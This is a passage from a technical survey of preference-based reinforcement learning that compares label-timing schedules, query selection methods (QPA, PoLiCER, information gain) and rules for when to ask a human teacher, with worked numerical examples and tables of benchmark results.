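Once a team decides to label throughout training, it has to decide how fast to spend the budget. Christiano and colleagues asked most often at the start. On the robot tasks, they collected 25% of the labels from an untrained policy. With a budget of 700, that is 175 labels. They collected the other 525 at a rate proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of steps so far. The rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a third after 4 million.

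Adding up the rate from the start of training gives the share of the later labels used by step T. In a run of 20 million steps, a length assumed here for illustration, that share is

ln(1 + T / 2,000,000) / ln 11

It reaches one half when 1 + T / 2,000,000 equals the square root of 11, or about 3.32. This happens when T is about 4.6 million, less than a quarter of the way through the run. The table compares this schedule with one that also starts with 175 labels but collects the rest at a constant rate.

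| Steps so far | Labels used, decaying rate | Labels used, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 175 |
| 1 million | 264 | 201 |
| 2 million | 327 | 228 |
| 5 million | 449 | 306 |
| 10 million | 567 | 438 |
| 20 million | 700 | 700 |

The decaying schedule concentrates labels early in the run but continues collecting them throughout. It leaves 133 labels for the second half, and the rate falls to about 10 per million steps by the end. With human labels, the team could follow the formula only approximately, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

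On Atari, the initial batch of 500 labels was a smaller share of the 5,500-label budget. The labeling rate then fell more slowly, because the formula used 5 million in place of 2 million, and the team lowered the rate once every 5 million frames. Ibarz and colleagues used nearly the same formula, under which half of the 6,300 later labels fall in roughly the first 11.6 million of their 50 million steps.

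The Atari reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels. This limit matters most late in training, when a few new labels would otherwise be added to thousands of old ones. For example, if 100 new labels bring the total to 5,500, they make up 1.8% of all labels but 3.3% of the latest 3,000.

By the end of a run, the reward model no longer trained on the first 2,500 labels, which included all 500 from the untrained policy. That suits an agent that no longer makes its early mistakes, but the findings of McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model without those labels may train a new agent poorly. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label, and their frozen reward models still failed in three games, so keeping old labels does not fully solve the problem. Neither team compared keeping old labels with dropping them on the same task.

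### Exploring before the first query

An untrained policy produces little behavior worth comparing, and people find its incoherent movements hard to judge. *PEBBLE* therefore begins with an exploration period in which the agent has no task and is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

The exploration reward for a state is the logarithm of its distance from the k-th nearest state the agent has already visited. The reward is −2.3 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a distance of 2. This encourages the agent to spread out, so the stored experience comes to include a wider range of postures and movements. The teacher then compares clips from this experience, and the usual loop begins.

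Expert demonstrations can serve the same purpose. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, agents imitated an expert before the first query, so even the first 500 labels were for clips of purposeful play. In Q*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone led to no progress. Better early clips explain only part of this gain, because the demonstrations also trained the policy directly. Demonstrations can also hurt performance. In Enduro, the expert played relatively poorly, and agents with demonstrations did worse than agents without them.

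Exploration has the advantage that nobody needs to perform the task. However, an agent that seeks unfamiliar states won't necessarily find useful ones. A robot can adopt thousands of different postures on the floor without ever standing up, and the labels will then cover only those postures. Later queries are still needed to cover what exploration missed.

### Comparing three schedules

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the shape of the schedule matters when labelling continues throughout training. This benchmark for preference-based methods has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. It uses only simulated teachers, so researchers can measure exactly how well the agent has learned the task. On the walking tasks, the score is the agent's true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the arm tasks, it is the success rate.

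The benchmark includes an oracle and five imperfect teachers. One samples its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third skips pairs in which neither clip shows enough good behaviour, a fourth declares ties between similar clips, and a fifth gives more weight to the end of each clip. Each imperfect teacher differs from the oracle in one way, which makes the effect of that flaw easy to isolate.

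To compare schedules, Lee and colleagues ran *PEBBLE* with the oracle ten times under each one. The uniform schedule had the same number of queries in every session. The decaying schedule started at twice that number and fell, while the increasing schedule started at half and rose. The total was the same in all three. With 1,000 labels in ten sessions, for example, the first session would have 100 labels under the uniform schedule, 200 under the decaying one and 50 under the increasing one.

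The rule-based schedules brought no big gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe them as less effective than the uniform one. The schedules' exact shapes are uncertain. The published formula for the decaying schedule uses the length of an episode as its time constant. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a session every 20,000 steps, that would put almost 90% of the labels in the first session. But the first session was only twice the normal size, so the actual decay was probably much gentler.

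This result is consistent with the failure of offline labelling in 2017, because the two experiments varied different things. Christiano and colleagues compared labelling throughout training with having no later labels. Lee and colleagues made a much smaller change by moving some labels earlier or later. Even their decaying schedule leaves 800 of the 1,000 labels in the example above for later sessions, so every agent could still receive corrections after its behaviour changed.

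The starting conditions differed too. All of Lee and colleagues' agents explored before the first query, so even a small first session included varied clips, while Christiano and colleagues' offline agents had only clips from an untrained policy. *PEBBLE* also recalculates the rewards for old experience, so a late label can still change what the agent learns from it, which probably makes an imperfect schedule less harmful.

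Query selection may have further reduced the differences between schedules. The system drew clips from all stored experience, so a late query could still concern early behaviour. The error-free teacher and the detailed rewards of the four tasks also made learning relatively easy. The schedule might matter more in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and new behaviour appears suddenly.

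None of the three schedules put the whole budget in the first session after exploration, so the comparison doesn't show whether good exploration can replace later labels in tasks like these, as Zhan and colleagues' theorem allows under stricter assumptions. As a next step, Lee and colleagues propose a schedule that adapts during training. A fixed formula assigns the same number of queries to a session whether the policy has just discovered a new way of moving or has barely changed since the last session.

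## Asking about what the agent does now

PEBBLE and the methods built on it draw their clips from stored experience, so even in a late labelling session, people can be judging behaviour from a policy the agent no longer uses. This was less of a problem in the 2017 system, which drew its clips from fresh experience.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why elaborate methods for picking the queries that would most improve the reward model often did little better than picking pairs at random. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers who want different things, also gained only modestly from choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than it needed, and the amount of behaviour in each query mattered more.

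Hu and colleagues argue that a query can be informative about the reward and still irrelevant to the agent. If the clips show behaviour the agent no longer produces, the answer corrects the reward model for states the agent no longer visits, and the agent learns almost nothing. They call this query-policy misalignment.

### A better reward model and the same policy

Suppose a simulated robot has learned to walk with short steps but would earn more reward with long ones. Most of its stored experience dates from when it lay on the floor or crawled. The table gives the reward per step for each behaviour and the reward model's predictions before and after some new labels. In this example, the labels fully correct the predictions for the two behaviours they compare and leave the other predictions unchanged.

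| Behaviour | Share of stored steps | True reward | Prediction now | After labels on lying and crawling | After labels on short and long steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 60% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Crawling | 30% | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Short steps | 8% | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Long steps | 2% | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Average error over the store | | | 1.95 | 0.15 | 1.80 |
| True reward the policy earns | | | 4 | 4 | 6 |

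Labels on lying and crawling remove 92% of the average error. The robot still takes short steps afterwards, because the model still predicts a reward of 5.5 for short steps and 4.5 for long ones. Labels on the two kinds of walking remove only 8% of the error, but they reverse the model's ranking of short and long steps, the one comparison the policy depends on, and the robot's true reward rises by half.

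Only 0.32% of random pairs from the store compare a short step with a long one, so random selection would rarely find this useful comparison. If the robot's recent behaviour is 80% short steps and 20% long ones, 32% of random pairs from recent clips include one of each.

In a real network, unlike in the table, a label on crawling can also shift the predictions for walking. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in actual training runs. In a small navigation task, an agent had to cross a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving up to one unit in each direction per step. An oracle gave eight labels in all, one per session, on clips of five steps. The team ran PEBBLE with random queries, with queries on which several reward models disagreed, and with queries drawn from the latest behaviour.

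The first two rules usually selected clips from outside the region that the policy was visiting at the time. The agent that received labels on its latest behaviour learned much faster. On three running and walking tasks, the team also measured how probable the actions in the queried clips were under the current policy. The actions were improbable in PEBBLE's queries and much more probable once the system drew on recent clips. Switching to recent clips was enough on its own to improve performance considerably.

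### Recent clips and mixed replay

The remedy, query-policy alignment (QPA), needs about 20 changed lines of code. It keeps a small buffer of the latest episodes, usually ten, alongside the full store. At each session, it picks random pairs of clips from the small buffer, refits a single reward model to all the labels so far and, like PEBBLE, recomputes the stored rewards. The purest version would pause training, run the current policy for a while and query only that behaviour, but this would require extra experience.

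The second part of the method changes what the agent trains on. The critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation, learns from batches of stored steps. In a store of 500,000 steps, the latest 10,000 make up 2%, so a random batch of 1,024 contains about 20 of them. The reward model would then be most accurate on behaviour that the critic seldom trains on. QPA draws half of each batch from the full store and half from the small buffer, which raises the number of recent steps to about 522. Once the label budget runs out, QPA goes back to sampling the whole store evenly.

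Hu and colleagues support the design with a bound on how wrong the critic can be about the current policy:

average value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error and α is the critic's estimation error, both measured over the situations and actions the current policy visits. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in the experiments, is the weight training gives to reward one step later. An average reward error of 0.05 can therefore become a value error of 5. Errors elsewhere don't enter the formula, which is the argument for collecting labels on what the current policy does.

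The team offers the bound as intuition, and it is weaker than it looks. The proof assumes that the mix of situations stays the same from one step to the next, which is only roughly true when every episode starts similarly. The bound also covers only the critic's error on what the policy already does. To improve, the agent has to know whether something it rarely does would be better, and the critic can misjudge this even if its average error over the agent's usual behaviour is small.

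QPA's third part, which is unrelated to recency, cuts 20 pairs of 35- to 45-step snippets from each labelled pair of 50-step clips and gives each new pair the original label. This produces more training data from the same answers but assumes that the better clip is also better in most of its parts.

### What the experiments found

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. An oracle supplied the labels. The main baselines were PEBBLE and SURF, which both picked queries by disagreement among three reward models. SURF also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions about unlabelled pairs. The last column gives the result of an agent trained on the true reward. Scores are success rates on the arm tasks and average returns on the others.

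| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
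| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row, but the evidence for it is strong on the simpler walking tasks and weak on the robot arms. In two-legged walking, QPA with 60 labels beat PEBBLE's score of 571 with 150 labels. With 100 labels each, QPA led by 414 points, with standard deviations of 133 and 163. In four-legged walking, it led by 179 points, but both standard deviations were about 300. On the drawer task, it led by only 7 percentage points, with standard deviations above 40. Asking about recent behavior also did not make up for having far too few labels. With 5,000 labels, none of the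 methods got the humanoid to stand reliably.

The comparison also understates how recent PEBBLE's clips already were. Hu and colleagues describe the baselines as drawing on the entire store, but their settings list a query buffer size of 100 for PEBBLE and 10 for QPA. These experiments therefore often compared querying from the last 100 episodes with querying from the last 10.

In tests that added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, mixed replay on its own helped slightly on some tasks, and the two worked best together. Snippets usually helped too. QPA did worse without mixed replay, but raising the share of recent data in each batch from 50% to 80% made little difference.

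Hu and colleagues also tested broader coverage by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store, in the hope of finding better behaviour there, but performance fell. They argue that old clips contain good behaviour only by chance, and that exploration should come from the policy. Their training algorithm rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and removing that reward made QPA worse. A policy that never varied would fill the recent buffer with copies of the same behaviour.

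### Likelihood instead of age

A clip's age is only a rough guide to whether it still reflects the agent's current behavior. A robot may change how it uses its legs but keep the same arm movements for the rest of training, so an old clip of the arms is still current. But after a sudden change in the reward model, even a clip from the last few episodes may be out of date.

*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents PoLiCER, a method that favours stored clips that are likely under the current policy. A clip's likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each of its actions in the situations shown. A ten-step clip has a likelihood of 0.35 if the policy would repeat each action with probability 0.9, but only 0.001 if that probability is 0.5. Action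 probabilities can still mislead, because the policy might act the same way in a situation that it no longer reaches.

Heo and colleagues also describe a failure that aligned queries can cause. The labels cover a small area around the current policy, the reward model overfits to the early ones, and the critic then overestimates the agent's future reward. The critic makes such errors worse because it learns from the reward for one step plus its own estimate for the next. If the reward model overrates a way of shuffling by 0.1 per step, the critic can come to overrate it by 10 when γ is 0.99. Training then strongly favors shuffling, and the next clips show more of it.

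Later labels can contradict early ones, but a network trained for a long time on a few early examples may adapt poorly to new data. PoLiCER therefore selectively resets the reward estimator and its associated critic during training, based on the critic's outputs. After a reset, the network can fit early and late labels together without first undoing its fit to the early ones. However, a reset can't add labels for behaviour that nobody has judged, so it addresses the overfitting more directly than the narrow coverage that causes it.

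Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on a range of locomotion and robot-arm tasks. This result supports combining the two parts, but doesn't by itself show whether the gain comes from better queries or from the resets.

### What recency costs

Once a policy has settled into a gait, its last ten episodes look very similar. Two clips might differ in total reward by only 0.2, in which case the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person would pick the better one 55% of the time. An oracle always picks the better one, so experiments with oracles don't show this label noise, which is the main disadvantage of comparing recent clips with each other.

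Hu and colleagues saw some of this even with an oracle. Shrinking the buffer from ten episodes to five did not always help, and they suspected the pairs had become too similar to be informative. A buffer of 50 episodes lost the advantage in four-legged running, but they used buffers of 30 or 60 on the robot-arm tasks, so the right age for a clip varies by task.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) measured this drawback more directly in *PB²*. Their simulated teacher answered at random whenever the returns of two clips differed by less than a set fraction of the larger one. With a fraction of 10%, clips with returns of 40 and 43 get a random label, while clips with returns of 40 and 50 get a correct one. Under that rule, QPA reached a return of about 400 in two-legged walking, and PEBBLE reached about 350. Most of QPA's large lead over PEBBLE in the original experiments may therefore depend on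 a teacher who can tell nearly identical clips apart.

Narrow queries can also keep the agent in a poor region. In a navigation task, Driss and colleagues gave their own method and QPA the same four initial labels, which led both reward models to favour the upper left of the map. After 20 labels, the QPA agent was still there. All its recent clips came from that region, so the labels could rank places within it but couldn't show that another region was better. In a separate navigation test with only four labels, QPA had the worst average of five methods, at −406 against −324 for PEBBLE. With ten labels it had the best, at −112. Results varied widely between the five runs, but they suggest that querying recent clips is a poor rule until the reward model is roughly correct.

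Another drawback is forgetting. Clips from a competent walker no longer show falls, so the system stops collecting labels on falling. QPA keeps its old labels, which offers some protection. Systems that discard them, such as Christiano and colleagues' Atari agent, have less protection. Even with the old labels in the data, fitting a network to many new labels on good walking can shift its predictions for falling.

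If the policy starts falling again, the recent buffer will soon contain falls, and the next session can correct the reward model. This is only possible until the labels run out. In the two-legged tasks, QPA asked ten queries every 20,000 steps, so it used up its 100 labels after roughly 200,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues' finding applies here too, since labels that follow one agent closely may work poorly for a new one.

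### Variety near the current policy

Hu and colleagues found that asking about old clips wasted labels, and Driss and colleagues found that recent clips from one agent were too alike. Both findings can hold if the missing variety has to come from new behaviour close to what the agent can already do.

Driss and colleagues produce it by training three agents on one shared reward model. One agent only maximises the predicted reward, much as in QPA. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting situations from which a classifier can tell which agent is acting, but only while their predicted return stays within 10% of the first agent's. The system then asks people to compare clips from different agents. After each refit of the reward model, the system suspends the bonus for a time so that all three agents can adapt to the new reward.

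With an error-free teacher, this method did about as well as QPA. When the teacher labeled close pairs at random, the method scored about 750 in two-legged walking, nearly twice QPA's score. The bonus seems essential, because a version that gave each agent its own reward model and no bonus performed much like QPA. The method has to train several agents at once, and using more than three or four brought little further gain.

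Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a single agent and direct it to explore situations that are near its current behaviour but have few labels. They argue that reward models are reliable on familiar behaviour but fail just outside it, where the next policy update will take the agent. Their queries mix clips from inside and outside the familiar region. They report that the method uses both labels and experience more efficiently than the baselines on continuous control tasks.

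Other methods choose pairs that are easier to tell apart. *DAPPER* (2025) takes one clip from the current policy and the other from an earlier policy, favouring earlier policies that a trained classifier rates as easy to distinguish from the current one. The queries therefore include past behaviour, but every answer still concerns what the agent does now. A drawback is that DAPPER trains a policy until its reward converges in every round. *S-EPOA* (2024) has the agent learn a set of skills before any labelling, then chooses pairs partly by how much the skills differ in estimated reward. Its tests included a teacher with a 20% error rate.

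Most of these experiments use simulated teachers, so it is still uncertain whether querying recent clips helps as much with human labels as with an oracle's. Hu and colleagues ran one small test in which two of them gave 100 labels on cheetah running, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The human labels also prevented an error that the oracle's labels encouraged. The oracle judged clips only by forward speed, so it preferred a cheetah sliding on its back to one standing still, and agents trained on its labels sometimes rolled over.

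But the two labellers could skip any pair that was too hard to judge, and skipped pairs did not count towards the 100. If recent clips produce more pairs that look the same, labellers would probably skip more of them, and the label count leaves out the time spent watching skipped pairs.

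## Deciding whether a query is worth asking now

Even a label on the agent's latest behaviour is wasted if the agent would act the same way whatever the answer. Decision theory has a standard measure for this, the expected value of information, which compares what the agent can expect to earn with the answer and without it. For a preference query:

value = n × (reward with the answer − reward without it) − cost

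Here n is the number of episodes left, both rewards are expected values per episode, and the cost is the person's time measured in units of reward. A query is worth asking if its value is positive.

### A worked example

Suppose the labels so far leave two reward functions equally likely. The agent can follow three policies. Policy A earns 10 per episode under the first reward function and 0 under the second, and policy B does the reverse. Policy C earns 6 under both. Without further information, A and B each have an expected reward of 5, so the agent chooses C.

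Now suppose the answer to a query indicates the correct reward function 90% of the time. A's expected reward rises to 9 if the answer indicates the first function, and B's does if it indicates the second. Either way, the agent can expect 9 instead of 6, so the answer is worth 3 per remaining episode. If the answer is right only 60% of the time, the favoured policy has an expected reward of 6, the same as C, so the answer is worth nothing and asking for it wastes the person's time.

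The result also depends on the alternatives. If C earned 9, even the 90% answer would be worthless, although the agent would be just as unsure about the reward.

Earlier answers reduce the value of later ones. Suppose the first answer, which is 90% reliable, favours policy A, and the agent can ask a second, equally reliable question. The second answer has an 82% chance of agreeing with the first, and agreement would raise A's expected reward to 9.88. Otherwise, the two answers cancel out and the agent returns to C. The average is 9.18, only 0.18 more than the 9 the agent already expected. If both answers agree, a third adds nothing, because A would remain the best choice even if the third contradicted them.

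Valuing queries one at a time can also underestimate their value. Two answers that are each right 60% of the time are worthless separately. But they agree 52% of the time, and the favoured policy then has an expected reward of 6.92. If they disagree, the agent still has C. The pair is therefore worth 0.48 per episode, but most practical rules look only one query ahead, so a system using one would never ask the first question.

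### Why the same query can be worth more early

If making a query reduces reward by 30 units, the 90% answer has a net value of 2,970 units with 1,000 episodes left, 270 with 100 left, and zero with ten left. An earlier answer is worth more because the agent can use it for more episodes.

This assumes that the agent already knows how to carry out A and B, which is rarely true early in training. If it needs 200 episodes after the answer to learn either policy, and follows C in the meantime, the value with 1,000 episodes left falls to 2,370. With 200 left, the answer comes too late to help.

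The advantage of early queries also depends on what the training is for. If only the finished policy matters, n should count the episodes in which people will use that policy, not the training episodes. A late query can then be worth as much as an early one, if enough time remains to train on the answer.

Calculating these values exactly is impractical for neural networks. For each candidate query, the system would have to refit the reward model and retrain the policy once for every possible answer. A pool of 1,000 pairs would take 2,000 training runs, so practical methods use substitutes that need less computation.

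### Disagreement between reward models

The substitute that is simplest to compute is a measure of how uncertain the predicted answer is. Christiano and colleagues drew a large pool of pairs, used each reward network in their ensemble to predict the person's choice, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Another method uses a single network and selects the pairs whose predicted answers have the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer.

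The table shows how these measures differ for three pairs of clips. Each row gives three networks' estimates of the chance that a person will prefer the first clip.

| Predictions | Variance | Entropy of the average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.00 bit | 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 |

Entropy cannot distinguish the first pair from the second. The networks make conflicting predictions about the first pair, so the person's answer would show which of them are wrong. For the second pair, every network predicts that the person is about equally likely to choose either option, so either answer would be consistent with all of them. Variance and information gain (explained below) both distinguish the two pairs.

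In their benchmark, Lee and colleagues compared several methods of selecting queries on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task. Selecting by disagreement or entropy worked better than selecting at random. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour did not, and it made selection slower.

Choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties than the other methods when the teacher declared similar clips tied and the budget was 2,000 queries. The agents still earned higher returns, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how much information uncertain pairs give the reward model. However, the teachers were all simulated, and people tend to make more errors on pairs that are hard to judge.

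Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, found that selecting queries by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They called this method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to choose queries by their expected value of information. The worked example suggests that results are mixed partly because disagreement shows that the reward is uncertain, but not whether the policy depends on the answer.

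### Questions that people can answer

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to suit its user. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that a popular selection method would offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but the user couldn't tell the two speeds apart. If the user prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point and be much easier to answer.

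Volume removal, the popular method, chooses queries to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score under this method. The score depends only on how evenly the two answers split on average, and the split is perfectly even for identical clips because the person chooses at random. The method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on another pair before it finds an identical one.

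They use information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty

The first term is the entropy of the system's prediction. The second is the entropy the answer would still have if the system knew the true reward function, averaged over the candidates. For identical clips, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. If the person would certainly choose the first clip under half the candidates and the second clip under the other half, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

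Choosing the query with the highest gain each time comes close to the best possible plan. By a standard result for greedy selection, a sequence chosen this way gives at least 95% of the information in the best sequence if it is about three times as long. The proof assumes a finite set of possible queries and ignores sampling error. Bıyık and colleagues report that their method learned faster than volume removal in simulation, and that people found its questions easier to answer, both in simulation and with a real robot.

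*SENIOR* looks for easy pairs without a model of the person. It estimates how much the robot's gripper moves in each clip, because a clip of a motionless robot shows little about the task even if its reward is uncertain. It keeps the 30% of random pairs with the most movement, then selects the pairs whose two clips differ most in their main direction of motion. A separate bonus rewards the agent for going to places that it has seldom visited but that appear often in the labelled clips.

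On six simulated robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 250 to 1,000 labels, adding the selection rule and the exploration bonus to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding them to MRN, a method that also tunes the reward model by its effect on the critic, raised it from 54% to 97%. Each part helped on its own. The selection rule mattered most for locking a door, and the exploration bonus mattered most for pressing a handle. In the door-locking task, the MRN version reached nearly 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

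These gains likely come from clips with more movement being more relevant to the task. They can't come from easier questions, because a scripted teacher supplied every label and can compare any two clips equally easily. In a separate test, making 10% of the labels wrong sharply reduced performance, so easier pairs could help further if they prevented human errors. *SENIOR* doesn't test whether they do, since even its trials on a real robot arm used policies trained in simulation without human labels.

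### When to stop asking

Information gain also leads to a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's gain. The penalty can reflect the person's time or how many similar questions they have already answered. They prove that the system should stop exactly when every available query's penalty exceeds its gain.

In the worked example, the first 90% answer carries 0.53 bits. If each answer agrees with the ones before it, the second carries 0.21 bits and the third 0.03. If a query had to yield at least 0.05 bits to be worth asking, the system would stop after two agreeing answers. This threshold is hard to choose because the method doesn't determine how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

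The rule works because information has diminishing returns. On average, earlier answers can only reduce the information a later query adds, so a query that isn't worth asking now won't become worth asking after more answers. Expected reward doesn't always have diminishing returns, as the two 60% answers show. A rule that stopped when no single query raised the expected reward would skip both queries, although their answers are useful together.

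The proof also assumes that the set of possible queries is fixed, but in preference-based reinforcement learning it changes as the policy learns. A system that stops asking queries when its current clips would provide little new information should therefore be able to start asking again.

### Querying above a threshold

Information gain can choose the best query in a pool, but a training system also has to decide whether to query in a given round. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, propose a threshold for this decision. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and the previous round's policy once each. The system then draws pairs of plausible reward functions and measures how much the two functions in each pair disagree about the difference in reward between the runs. If one function puts the difference at 3 and the other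 at 1, they disagree by 2. The system queries only if the average disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

When the system doesn't ask, its reward functions nearly agree on how the two runs compare, so the mistake it can make is small. This leads to a guarantee on both the number of queries and the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy. If T is the number of rounds and d the number of features in the reward, then apart from constants and logarithms:

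regret ≤ εT√d + terms that grow no faster than √T

queries ≤ d⁴γ⁴ / ε²

Here γ measures how hard it is to estimate the reward from preferences. Halving the threshold halves the first regret term but allows four times as many queries. The table shows this trade-off for 10,000 rounds and includes only the factors T and ε.

| Threshold ε | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
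| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

At the lowest threshold, the guarantee allows a query in every round. Wu and Sun cite an earlier result that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on the number of rounds in the worst case.

For a fixed threshold, the limit on queries barely depends on how long training lasts. The system can therefore query often while its estimates are poor and less often as they improve, without a preset schedule. If the agent later reaches situations where the reward functions disagree, the queries resume, which can't happen under the decaying schedules described earlier.

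Pairing a clip from the current policy with one from the previous policy also reduces the chance that the two are too similar to compare, which is the drawback of recent clips described earlier.

The factors left out of the table can be large. With ten features, d⁴ alone is 10,000, so the guarantee is not very informative for a run with 1,000 labels. The proof also assumes that known features describe both the reward and how the environment changes. Wu and Sun's second algorithm handles more general cases by maintaining probability distributions over rewards and environments, but these are hard to compute exactly for neural networks. Their work is theoretical and doesn't show how well a threshold works with real people.

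### Choosing a batch by experimental design

If the system checks a threshold every round, a person must be available every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead let the agent collect unlabelled pairs of runs until the pairs contain enough new information to justify a labelling session.

The system tracks how much the comparisons cover with a matrix like the Σ that Zhan and colleagues used, which records the feature differences between compared runs. The matrix's determinant grows as the comparisons cover more of the features, and the system starts a new session once the determinant exceeds (1 + C) times its value after the last one. If C is 1, the determinant has to double, so when every pair adds the same amount of information about a single feature, each batch takes roughly twice as many rounds to collect as the one before. Sessions therefore become rarer as training goes on.

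The system labels only part of the batch. It repeatedly selects the pair that would increase the determinant most, and stops once the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would give.

For example, suppose the matrix starts as the identity and a batch contains ten pairs. One pair differs by 3 in speed, one differs by 2 in height, and the other eight differ by 0.5 in speed. Labelling all ten once would raise the determinant from 1 to 12 × 5 = 60. Labelling just the pair with the large speed difference raises it to 10, adding the height pair raises it to 50, and labelling the first pair again raises it to 95. These three labels therefore raise the determinant more than labelling all ten pairs once, even though two of them are for the same pair.

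The number of sessions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising C from 1 to 3 halves the upper bound on sessions but increases the upper bound on regret by about 41%. The theory doesn't guarantee that the selection reduces the number of queries in every task, since some tasks need a query in almost every round to keep regret at its lowest possible rate.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, running each version ten times with labels from a program. The version that selected within batches performed best and used far fewer queries than the versions that queried every round or labelled whole batches. But balancing a pole is an easy task, and the labels didn't come from people, who can get tired or disagree.

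A query can score well on the determinant by providing information about any feature, even one that doesn't affect which policy is best, so the determinant doesn't measure a query's value in the sense of the worked example.

### Asking during a task

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) comes closest to calculating the actual value of a query. This is possible because the robot has finished its main training and only needs to find out which task its user wants. Before deployment, the robot learns how much reward to expect from each action under many possible tasks. During deployment, it keeps a probability for each task and can ask the user to choose between two actions.

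At each step, the system considers possible pairs of actions. For each pair, it works out how likely each answer is, how that answer would change the task probabilities, and which action would then be best. The value of the query is

average over answers of (best expected reward after the answer) − best expected reward now

If the highest value exceeds a threshold, the robot asks that question and updates its probabilities. The calculation requires no retraining, so it is fast enough to repeat during the task. The threshold serves as the cost, and Myers and colleagues set it by trying values until the robot asked about as many questions as they wanted.

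To simplify the estimate of future rewards, the calculation assumes that the robot will ask no more questions, which makes the estimate too low. It also averages the rewards that the robot could earn if it already knew the task, which makes the estimate too high.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one of two rooms but doesn't know which, and a correct delivery is worth 10. The corridor forks further ahead. Continuing down the corridor appears to be worth 10 under either task, because each estimate assumes that the robot will take the correct turn. Without asking, the robot would choose correctly only half the time and earn 5 on average. But a question at the fork would be worth up to 5, so the robot will probably ask it there and earn close to the estimated 10. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors may partly cancel in this way.

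Myers and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator where the car could change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The hidden tasks were different preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. One baseline asked at random, and another asked when the reward of the best action was most uncertain. The new method scored higher than both with fewer questions on average, and it kept its advantage across different thresholds. These tests used a simulated expert, but they also report that people in a user study preferred the method's questions and driving to the baselines'.

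The uncertainty baseline probably wastes questions in cases like the corridor before the fork, where the robot is unsure which room to deliver to but should keep going whatever the answer. However, the method needs a set of possible tasks in advance, which an agent learning a new behaviour from scratch does not have.

### Asking when progress stalls

A simpler method is to query only when the agent stops improving. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present SPARQ, which requests help when performance falls by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, called the patience period. They suggest making this period one or two times the length of a typical episode. After each request, SPARQ waits for a fixed period before making another, and it stops when the budget runs out.

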